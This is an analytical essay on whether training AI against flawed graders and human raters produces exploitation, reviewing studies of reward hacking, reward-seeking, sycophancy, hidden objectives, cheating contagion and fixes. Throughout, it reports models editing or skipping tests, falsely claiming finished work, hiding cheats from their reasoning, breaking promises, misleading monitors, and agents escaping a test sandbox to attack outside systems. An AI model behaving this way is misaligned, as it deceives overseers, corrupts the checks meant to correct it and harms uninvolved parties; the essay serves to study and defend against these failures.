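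Thaman compares two finished models that started from the same pretrained base. DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly by imitating good answers, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 cheated 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%, with a similar gap in all four families of tasks. Their training also differed in other ways, so Thaman presents this as strong evidence of an association and not as a controlled experiment. Among OpenAI's models, too, those trained most heavily by reinforcement learning cheated more than GPT-4o.

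Gui interprets the agents' fruitless searches for answers in sealed environments as a shortcut they learned in training environments where answers did leak. Gui had no access to the models' training and couldn't check this.

According to Rogero, OpenAI's models spent over two months exploiting an internal software system during training. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later had administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026, then removed the models' access, repaired the faults and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and the attack on Hugging Face followed soon after. Rogero concludes that training had reinforced a tendency to look for exploits together. The sequence fits that explanation, but nobody has compared these models with a version trained without the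 exploits.

The evidence for exploitation is firmer for coding tasks than for sycophancy, which more optimisation sometimes reduced. But heavy training doesn't always lead to frequent cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were also trained partly with reinforcement learning, and Thaman didn't catch either of them cheating on any standard task.

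## Is cheating a test the same as exploiting a human rater?

The clearest evidence that more training produces more exploitation comes from coding agents, but Yudkowsky was writing about people in item 20. A unit test is a short program that checks one piece of code. It lacks human weaknesses such as vanity and fatigue, so an agent that exploits a gap in a test supports item 20 only if that gap counts as a human error.

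### Two readings of item 20

On the narrow reading, item 20 covers only the mistakes people make when they judge an answer. This reading fits the wording best, because Yudkowsky's explanation concerns predicting human answers, and a test suite doesn't predict anyone's answer. Coding hacks would then support item 18, on corrupting the source of the reward, or the more general Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes a worse guide once someone aims at it.

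On the broad reading, a flawed test is a human error made in advance. A programmer who checks a Fibonacci function on three inputs has already decided to approve any program that gets those three right. The error is systematic because the test passes the same faulty program every time it runs. An automated test can also miss much the same errors as the person it replaces, as Wen and colleagues found when they used two easy tests in place of human raters.

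The broad reading makes item 20 less informative, though. Almost any flawed score is the result of someone's design mistake, so item 20 would cover nearly every failure of training against a score, and we would learn nothing specific about raters from it. The broad reading also obscures a practical difference between tests and raters. A developer who finds a missing test can fix the gap permanently by adding it, but replacing a rater who prefers confident answers doesn't remove the problem, because the next rater will prefer them too.

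*Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates "misspecified-reward exploitation", where reinforcement learning strengthens an unwanted behaviour because the reward function scores it highly, from "task gaming", where a model cheats on a task described in its prompt. Item 20 is about what training strengthens, so it concerns the first kind. A trained model that cheats on a benchmark is gaming a task, which supports item 20 only if flawed scores in training taught it to cheat. A chatbot that learned flattery from its ratings has exploited its reward without cheating on any task.

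### A skipped test, a flattering summary and a biased grader

Suppose a coding agent can't fix a bug, so it marks the failing test to be skipped. The test suite reports no failures and the agent receives full reward. On the narrow reading, this case belongs under item 18, because nobody misjudged the code and the agent interfered with the process that produces the score. On the broad reading, the developer made a mistake by treating a skipped test as a pass. That mistake is regular and easy to describe, but it is weak evidence about human raters, since almost anyone who saw the skipped test would object.

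Now suppose the agent fixes two bugs out of three and writes a polished summary claiming it fixed and tested everything. A busy reviewer reads the summary instead of the code and approves it. If that approval feeds into training, this is item 20 on both readings, even though the work is code, because a person has made a predictable mistake and the model has gained from it. Few published coding failures clearly qualify, however. Transluce's agents falsely claimed approval, but Transluce didn't trace even those claims to a reward in training.

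The readings are hardest to apply when a language model grades the summary in place of the reviewer, because no person judged the work. But the grader learned from human writing, and perhaps from human ratings, so it may share the reviewer's bias toward confident summaries. A reward model trained on people's choices is similar, and item 20 plainly applies to reward models. The error comes from people only if the grader learned its bias from them. A developer could test this by showing the high-scoring outputs to people who have the same information as the grader and checking whether they approve too.

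The narrow reading handles these cases better, so most hacked tests are evidence for item 18 or Goodhart's law rather than for item 20. They could still be evidence about human raters if hacking tests teaches models something more general than the individual hacks. Skipping tests wouldn't help an agent exploit someone grading essays, but an agent that has learned to work out what its grader wants and supply it could exploit a person as readily as a program.

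### Isolated tricks or reward-seeking?

Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, call this more general tendency reward-seeking (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A "belief" here is information the model has absorbed and acts on.

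A model can hack rewards without seeking them, for example if it skips difficult tests out of habit, regardless of what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) notes that a reward-seeker can also behave well and use no hacks. When the grader rewards what the developer intended, a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one do the same thing, so watching them doesn't reveal which is which.

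Putting a grader's preference in the prompt sometimes exposes the difference. The researchers asked a copy of OpenAI's o3, saved late in training, for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But the method is unreliable because capable models can recognise such a prompt as a test. One model sided with users over the stated grader on the grounds that graders would reward doing so.

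Reading the model's written reasoning isn't enough either. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the model believed before giving it a task. They began with choices of programming style that have no right answer, such as whether to build a Python list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension.

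Researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. One copy's documents said that OpenAI's automated code grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used comprehensions.

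Let R be the share of programs that contain a feature f, such as comprehensions. G is the grader and D is the party with the opposite preference. The measure is

grader gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%. The gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users instead would have a negative gap, and one with only a general tendency to use comprehensions would use them equally often in both copies, giving a gap of zero.

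For most comparisons, the researchers converted each share to log-odds before subtracting, to avoid understating changes in features that are almost always present or absent. A rise from 1% to 5% is only four percentage points, but it is 1.65 in log-odds, about the same as the difference between 30% and 70% (1.69).

The method requires documents that describe two parties with conflicting preferences. In early trials the documents described only one party's preference, and models used it to guess what everyone else wanted. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must endorse the law, and started writing comprehensions. A model that reads only about the grader's preference could likewise follow it to please the user.

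### What happened over o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training. They set the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented European law, and set those three against one another. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 separate copies and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

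Averaged over all the tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three rivals grew between the early and late checkpoints, while the gaps between the rivals changed comparatively little. If the later checkpoints were simply absorbing documents better, or reasoning for longer and so recalling more of them, the gaps between the rivals would probably have widened too.

The increase was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on a set of agentic coding exercises, which are closer to what coding agents do for customers. The researchers don't know why the effect was weaker there. Such tasks may provoke less reward-seeking, or the models may have recalled the documents less often.

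Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of programming style. A supervisor makes the model promise not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its assignment. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
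|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had been breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewards honesty, even though, according to the same documents, OpenAI's leaders preferred a finished task. The pattern was the same in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports. A developer who saw only the 9% figure might conclude that the model was fairly honest, when its honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

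### Does the method measure what it claims to?

To check the method on models with known aims, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers suggest that the original model already favoured the grader and that their training only partly overcame this. That is plausible, since the training did move the model towards users, but it means that the sign of a gap is less trustworthy than a change in its size.

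A second check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. The average gap in favour of the grader on comprehensions was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood already had the impression that the Kimi model had learned to reward hack less thoroughly.

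Models that had learned to edit test files became more responsive to a grader's taste in Python style, even though the documents never mentioned editing test files. Their training had evidently taught them something more general than how to edit those files. This makes hacked tests more relevant to item 20 than the narrow reading suggests. However, the grader in the documents was automated, and the study didn't test what happens when a model's beliefs about human raters change.

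The trend also comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. The measure compares only the parties the documents describe, so it could miss a stronger influence on the model, such as OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour. The researchers had to adjust their documents and training repeatedly before the method worked reliably, so a gap of zero in another model might mean only that the model hadn't learned the documents' content.

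### A model that exploited errors nobody had rewarded

An earlier experiment at Anthropic came closer to item 20, because it involved errors in the kind of reward model that developers train on human preferences. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), made up 52 such errors. For example, reward models supposedly overrate recipes that contain chocolate, prefer an unidiomatic naming style for Python variables, and penalise advice to see a doctor.

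The researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents that described all 52 errors. This alone barely changed how often the model exploited them. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the errors and removed any training example where the other five could have applied. The model began to exploit those five more often too.

The model also exploited errors it first learned of from a prompt. In one test, the prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favor code blocks even where they serve no purpose. When the researchers asked about a different article, on solar panels, the model put part of its answer in a code block. It adopted the preferences described in an article more often when they were attributed to reward models than to other groups, such as mathematicians, so it wasn't just following any preference it read about.

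When the researchers left out the documents and kept the rest of the training, the model exploited the unrewarded errors far less. To learn the wider habit, the model therefore needed both to know about the scorer's errors and to be rewarded for exploiting some of them. It didn't need worked examples, because a version that went straight from the documents to reinforcement learning also learned to exploit the unrewarded errors.

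Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, replicated the main result with Llama 3.3 70B. Their model exploited the five held-out errors after they trained it on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, but it generalised worse when they trained it only to imitate the high-scoring ones. They also found an internal feature, a recurring pattern of activity in the model, that was active when the model exploited several unrelated errors, for example by recommending films or adding needless decimal places. The same feature is active on chemistry and other technical text, so it isn't specific to reward models.

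Marks and colleagues deliberately trained the model to pursue this objective and to conceal it, so that other teams could practise uncovering it. Their experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit a scorer's errors in general, but not that ordinary training produces such models. Still, ordinary training may supply both ingredients of the experiment. Papers about reward models' real biases toward length and flattery are public, so they can end up in training data, and the training may well reward some of the same errors.

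If such a model did arise by accident, the fact that training can reinforce only the answers a model actually produces would be less reassuring. A model that had learned to act on whatever it knew about its scorer could use a new exploit at its first chance.

### Do models aim at reward or follow habits?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning doesn't by default produce agents that want reward. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. An agent rewarded for fetching pizza may learn habits that lead to pizza without ever caring about the reward itself. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. He later limited the argument to methods that directly make rewarded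 behaviour more likely, which include much of the reinforcement learning used on language models.

The main objection is that training selects for results. When doing the task and scoring well require different behaviour, a policy of doing whatever scores well gets more reward than a policy of doing the task, so training should gradually favour it. This objection is weaker if the two almost never differ in training, because the same rewards would then strengthen either policy, but they do differ when tests are flawed. Language models are also trained on text about graders before reinforcement learning begins, so there is already some reasoning about graders for rewards to strengthen.

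The o3 results count against the idea that models have only fixed habits, because a habit of breaking promises wouldn't disappear when the model learned that its grader prefers honesty. But they don't show that the late checkpoint was a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and their main experiments never offered reward for leaving a task undone. The model that answered 4 when asked for an odd number came closer to Turner's test, but the researchers picked that transcript as an illustration.

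In 2026 the argument shifted to how widely models pursue reward, if they do. Critics pointed out in online debate that a model that always pursued reward would be nearly useless, because it would keep searching for answer keys that don't exist. Yet models that cheat heavily on benchmarks also do much honest work. The critics suggested that models pursue the score flexibly in "graded episodes", meaning exam-like tasks with a fixed goal and a score at the end, and try a new route when one fails. In ordinary conversation, they suggested, mostly reflexes remain, such as stock phrases that a model keeps using after the user has asked it to stop.

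Defenders of the o3 study replied that nobody had claimed models cheat all the time, and that users do run into reward hacking in everyday programming. Transluce's findings from real sessions support the second point. The defenders added that a model's good behaviour may also come from graders, because doing what the user wants may be the easiest way to score well when a grader applies broad criteria that are hard to guess.

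Evidence from inside the models fits both accounts. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents tasks differently depending on how easy they are to exploit, and that this difference grew over training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. The representation therefore affects behaviour, at least in training, but the critics would expect it to matter most there.

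The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. The critics accept that models sometimes adapt to what they believe a grader wants, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something models do only on particular kinds of task. Researchers could test how far it extends by giving the two copies of a model the same task twice, once with a visible score and once as a casual request, and comparing the grader gaps. A large gap on the casual request would be hard to explain as behaviour specific to tests.

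## Are these failures mundane and easy to see?

Models may flatter people and game their tests because they face the same incentives as waiters who praise whatever the customer orders and schools that teach to the test. If so, sycophancy and reward hacking may be a nuisance rather than a step towards the catastrophe Yudkowsky predicted. Users and evaluators also keep catching these failures, which suggests that raters are harder to exploit than item 20 implies.

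### The case that they are mundane

In early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins excessively. Rogero recounts that OpenAI traced this to a reward model meant to give the assistant a "nerdy" personality. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. Training exploited this quirk, much as the equations of preference learning predict, and the result was silly and easy to spot.

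Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who co-wrote *Catastrophic Goodhart*, gives the most sweeping version of this reply in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, though he calls himself fairly convinced, not certain. He describes current models as "really nice and somewhat naive". He has seen "way less" reward hacking than he would have expected from reinforcement learning, whereas the classic argument predicts a lot of it. He also notes that models write out much of their reasoning and that nobody has found them scheming there to take over the world.

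Turner separates specification gaming, such as hard-coding the answers to a test, from reward optimisation, or pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. He argues that what people have observed so far is "basically pure specification gaming", and he criticises Yudkowsky's list for forecasting doom from reward optimisation. That criticism fits items 18 and 19 better than item 16, where Yudkowsky denies that training on a score reliably produces a system that pursues it. Turner now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022.

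Ryan Greenblatt accepts much of this description but is far more worried. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he calls current models misaligned "in a mundane behavioral sense", meaning that they oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. He doesn't attribute this to coherent hostile goals or deliberate sabotage, but he thinks it would end in catastrophe if left unsolved, because a more capable model could pursue the appearance of success over longer periods and by more drastic means. His evidence is mostly his own experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks, where he expects such problems to be more common than in ordinary use.

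A model can learn a harmful shortcut without a hostile motive. Rogero describes an image-recognition model that was supposed to find pneumonia in chest X-rays but learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans. The error, transfer and exploitation parts of item 20 don't require hostility either. The argument that these failures are mundane therefore mainly challenges the claim about lethality, and it is a good challenge only if the shortcuts stay small.

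### Does cheating lead to worse conduct?

An early test was fairly reassuring. In 2024, Anthropic trained models on simple ways of gaming a score, such as praising a bad poem, and then gave them a chance to alter their own reward. According to Turner, the models did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

Later results are more worrying. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to reward hack. According to Rogero's summary, learning to reward hack drastically increased other misconduct, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Training with human feedback then removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, perhaps because raters corrected only the conduct they could see.

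Garriga-Alonso interprets the same research more hopefully. The misconduct decreased when researchers told the model during training that hacking was allowed, so he suggests that misconduct spreads when a model treats its own hacking as a sign that it is a bad model. If he is right, hacking alone doesn't cause the other misconduct. But a developer who hasn't noticed the hacking may not think to allow it explicitly.

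In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained on tasks that encourage reward hacking. Anthropic later gave this version a simulated cybersecurity test that it couldn't pass honestly and that offered an opportunity to attack an outside company. It attacked the company in 38% of runs, while eight production models, including the ordinary Opus 4.8, never did so.

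The comparison with the ordinary Opus 4.8 is good evidence that training a model to cheat can lead to more serious misconduct. We can't infer much from it about how often that happens by accident, because Anthropic chose the training tasks for their flaws and made the attack easy in order to measure willingness rather than skill. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking also explains why some of its production models try to escape their test environments more often than others, but it hasn't confirmed this.

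The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a real case of this kind. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped its isolated environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that communicated without permission, some 700 of which joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it. No person had ordered the break-in, which resulted from the ordinary aim of passing a test.

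Some commentators still consider the incident mundane. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) objects to describing the agents as a civilisation or a conspiracy. Olson writes, "The danger is real, but the failures were human", and blames OpenAI for lacking proper safeguards and not acting on early warnings. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton reports more dismissive replies, including one that the model had merely been trained on "Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". Newton answers that a company under attack has little reason to care where the idea came from.

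Olson is right about the safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the main model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. But OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to this model, and that training had reinforced it. Poor safeguards can explain why the attack got so far. Rewarded cheating can help explain why the agents attempted it at all, though OpenAI says only that this training "may have contributed".

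Anthropic's incidents better fit the view that these failures are mundane. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security exercises, after a configuration error left them connected to the internet. Anthropic considers the conduct serious but narrow. The models kept working on the exercises they had been given, didn't coordinate with other agents and didn't hide evidence of what they had done. Even so, they harmed parties that weren't involved in the exercises.

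### Cheating that spreads between agents

Cheating can also spread without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. As in *ImpossibleBench*, each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating, but an agent could report the fault.

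When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When Vaid added one sentence telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't told this.

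Catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, but can still learn from a rejected one how to pass a test that honest code can't. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

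These agents learned to cheat more, which is different from learning to lie or sabotage. The habit was also fairly shallow. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, it cheated 39% of the time. None of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated on the second problem.

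Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing one. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite. After seeing ten programs from an agent that had learned to cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in about 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. The models and tasks were different, so neither result supports a general ranking of developers.

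For item 20, contagion matters mainly because it makes a single grading error more harmful. If a test wrongly accepts one program, every agent that reads the record can follow that example.

### Visible to whom, and when?

There is good evidence that many failures are easy to see. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's odd behaviour within two days of completing the rollout. Garriga-Alonso reports that models admit to hacking when asked, and Greenblatt typically got an immediate admission when he asked whether a model had completed all its instructions.

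But we only know about the failures that somebody caught. Suppose a model has 100 obvious failures and 100 well-hidden ones, and reviewers catch 90 of the obvious ones but only 5 of the hidden ones. Then 90 of the 95 known failures will be obvious, even though half of all the failures are hidden. If the developer fixes every known failure, about nine in ten of the remaining 105 will be hidden. Greenblatt similarly thinks the failures that are easier to notice will improve fairly quickly, and he doubts that commercial pressure alone will fix the ones that are harder to measure.

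This calculation assumes that hidden failures exist, so it can't show that they do. If the absence of known failures counted as support for item 20, no evidence could count against it. Support has to come from cases in which someone learned the truth by means unavailable to the rater.

Item 20 needs errors that raters miss when they give their ratings, even if someone discovers them later. If a rater approves an invented quotation on Monday and a historian exposes it on Friday, training may already have rewarded the model for inventing it. Nobody could confirm that a model had fooled its raters unless someone else learned the truth, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments, where the researchers knew the correct answers. Flattery is a separate case, because a user may notice it and reward it anyway.

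### What hindsight can reveal

The Hugging Face attack was visible later but not clearly understood at the time. By OpenAI's account, the first unauthorised message between agents dates from 12 May, and one of its teams noticed such activity in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know its significance. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether its own data was affected.

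OpenAI adjusted its monitoring to look for this kind of behaviour only after the attack. It then found that cheating had been rising during training, and that training had already rewarded it. As far as OpenAI's examples show, the reward mostly didn't depend on a person's judgement, so this isn't direct evidence about human raters. But it does show that a developer can reinforce a failure before finding it.

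Anthropic also needed several attempts to find its incidents. Its tests before release had given no warning of misconduct this serious. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which happened in January and came to light only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. That is substantial reassurance about break-ins, but the first stage of the scan looked for signs of internet access, so it wouldn't have found a plausible falsehood that a rater had approved.

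### Better-informed judges

A judge with better information can sometimes find failures that the original grader missed. Hu and colleagues trained coding agents on flawed tests and also checked their programs with a stricter evaluator that played no part in the reward. In one set-up, the share of programs passing the flawed tests rose during training, while the share passing the strict evaluator stayed near zero. A developer who saw only the first score would have thought the agents were learning to program.

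Extra reviewers don't always help, though. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers often missed cheating unless he told them what kind to look for, and that even then they sometimes believed a model's misleading write-up. Runs in which the model cheated and overstated its results could look better to a reviewer than honest runs that achieved more. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, code review let fewer cheats through, but separate AI reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

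### Reading a model's reasoning

Written reasoning can reveal that a model is relying on a gap in its grading. Anthropic used a classifier to find training episodes in which a model recognised a rule and then found reasons not to follow it. Claude Mythos 5's most common reason was that the tests wouldn't check, which accounted for 42% of the flagged episodes, or roughly 1% of all its training episodes. A grader that saw only the finished work would have had no reason to object in many of these cases.

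OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The warning signs were visible in the agents' reasoning, but the system wasn't running on those tests.

In other cases, the reasoning was misleading. During the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was connected to the real internet. One of Anthropic's monitors treated this as true and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic made a similar mistake in its first public account, which relied on the model's statements about what it believed, and later withdrew that interpretation.

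Asking the model afterwards isn't fully reliable either. Claude Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers about whether its actions could have caused real harm, and it was more willing to admit the possibility when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Garriga-Alonso's observation that models confess when asked may well hold for simple coding hacks, but asking isn't a reliable way to detect failures in general.

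Hu and colleagues found that models can leave a cheat out of their reasoning even when nobody has trained them to conceal it. Two of the four models hid or disguised the cheat in about 30% of cases, and the other two did so almost every time. METR also found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Developers can make concealment worse by penalising visible bad reasoning, which can teach a model to hide that reasoning while it continues to misbehave.

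### Why later discovery still matters

Discovering a failure after training has rewarded it is consistent with the exploitation claim, but it is evidence against the claim that such failures are lethal if the developer discovers it early enough to act. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it stopped the tests, isolated the main model and delayed other training, which nobody could have done if the system had killed its raters.

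How reassuring this is depends on whether future failures will also leave survivors and legible evidence. One of the attack's independent investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". The record so far doesn't settle whether that forecast is right. Every serious failure described here was discovered, but several were found only through searches that nobody had thought to run when the failures happened.

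## How far have these failures been fixed?

Several remedies for these failures work well by their developers' own measurements, and some of the newest coding agents rarely cheat on a large public benchmark. But some of those agents may behave well partly because they can detect that they are being tested.

### Changing what the reward favours

OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, which removed the new thumbs-up signal along with the update's other changes. A developer who wants to keep such a signal has to decide how much weight to give it, and small changes in that weight can have large effects.

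Suppose a truthful answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main reward but 3 points lower on users' clicks. If clicks have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, flattery's overall advantage is 3w − (1 − w), or 4w − 1, which is positive when clicks make up more than a quarter of the reward. If a model starts out flattering 10% of the time and β = 0.1, training lowers flattery to 1.5% when clicks have a weight of 20%, but raises it to 45% when they have a weight of 30%.

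This sensitivity can also help the developer. As with the faulty proof, the developer only has to make an error smaller than the difference in quality between the answers, not eliminate it. But this has to hold for every kind of question, including those where nobody has noticed the error.

Another approach is to judge the ratings themselves. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team describes collecting replies that senior engineers at its company gave to a coding assistant. A language model labelled whether each reply approved of the work or objected, and separately whether that reaction was fair. It labelled a reaction "unreasonable" if the engineer rejected work that had followed the instructions correctly. Developers can use these labels to discount unfair feedback, though the labelling model could have its own biases.

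Training on this feedback improved results on five internal coding benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one. These benchmarks measure coding, so the gains don't show that the method reduces flattery. The engineers were also unusually demanding. Excluding the messages that set the initial task, 20.0% of their replies were negative and only 3.5% were positive. People who ask a chatbot about their marriage or business plan can't check the answer by running code, and may be much easier to please.

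The team chose not to train a reward model on the engineers' feedback because it expected a stronger coding model to exploit the differences between the reward model and what users wanted. A large developer therefore based a design decision on something close to item 20's exploitation claim.

Developers have published few before-and-after measurements of their fixes for sycophancy. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 flattered people less but discouraged them slightly more, which suggests that a correction can overshoot.

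### Closing loopholes in training tasks

With coding agents, developers can often remove the shortcut itself. Thaman cut cheating sharply by tightening the test environment, and *The Verification Horizon* describes in detail a similar approach used during training.

The Qwen team deleted later changes from each project's history and cut off network access where the task didn't need it. It also had a language model look for badly made tasks. Some had instructions that referred to private Slack conversations, and some had tests that required a spelling mistake in the output. Removing these tasks improved the trained model's results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

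Agents kept trying to cheat in the tightened environment. They searched the project's history in 21% of runs and tampered with the software that ran the tests in 8%. Those runs passed less often than the 60% average, which the team takes to mean that these shortcuts had become less rewarding. But agents also tend to cheat when they are stuck, so the lower pass rates may partly reflect harder tasks. Retrieving a ready-made solution still seemed to help, since agents passed in 72% of the runs where they did so.

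The team therefore added a monitor to the training. It compared each agent's commands, network use and edits with a list of known cheating patterns, and a match reduced the reward. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer read a sample of runs, and the team added any new trick that kept recurring to the list. These are the averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
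|---|---|---|
| Runs with detected cheating, passed or not | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed with detected cheating | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without detected cheating | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The monitored model solved 50% more tasks without detected cheating than the unmonitored model, but its total pass rate was lower. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would have preferred the model that cheated. In the unmonitored run, honest passes fell sharply late in training while the total pass rate could stay high. Similarly, in Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality fell while the proxy score rose.

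The same monitor both penalised cheating and counted it, which weakens these results. If the model learned a trick that wasn't on the list, the table would record it as an honest pass. Updating the list makes this less likely, but counts from a separate detector would have been more convincing.

Detectors exist for the clearest cases of reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several ways of catching agents that hard-coded answers or edited test files, and checked the results against human review. A language model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating. Adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

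### Forbidding the shortcut, or allowing it

The easiest remedy is an instruction not to cheat. METR found in 2025 that this barely helped on one task prone to cheating, but a larger study, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), found a substantial effect. It tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts, with each of the 1,518 runs audited. Without a warning, models cheated 33.0% of the time. A prompt that listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure reduced this to 8.5%.

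Even under that prompt, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than they had without it. Models also searched the web less and probed the test's infrastructure more, so a developer who tracked only web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

In inoculation prompting, developers take the opposite approach and tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. Suppose a model is told to solve a task honestly, but it edits a flawed test and earns the reward. Training then strengthens the habit of editing tests, and perhaps also a broader tendency to ignore what people ask for. If the developers had told the model it could exploit the test, the same edit would have followed instructions, and training would have had no disobedience to reinforce. Developers leave the permission out when they deploy the model.

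Anthropic tried this in its 2025 research on how reward hacking can lead to sabotage and deception. According to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki, it reduced misalignment by 75–90%. Rogero adds that the method lets developers keep learning where their tasks can be exploited, since it gives the model no incentive to avoid the exploits.

Rogero also notes that researchers have a poor understanding of why inoculation works, and that Anthropic's team recommends it only as one layer of defence. He points to gaps found by Dubiński and colleagues, whose paper *Conditional Misalignment* (2026) describes how common interventions can hide misconduct behind triggers in the context. A model might then behave well in ordinary conversations but badly when something in the prompt resembles its training.

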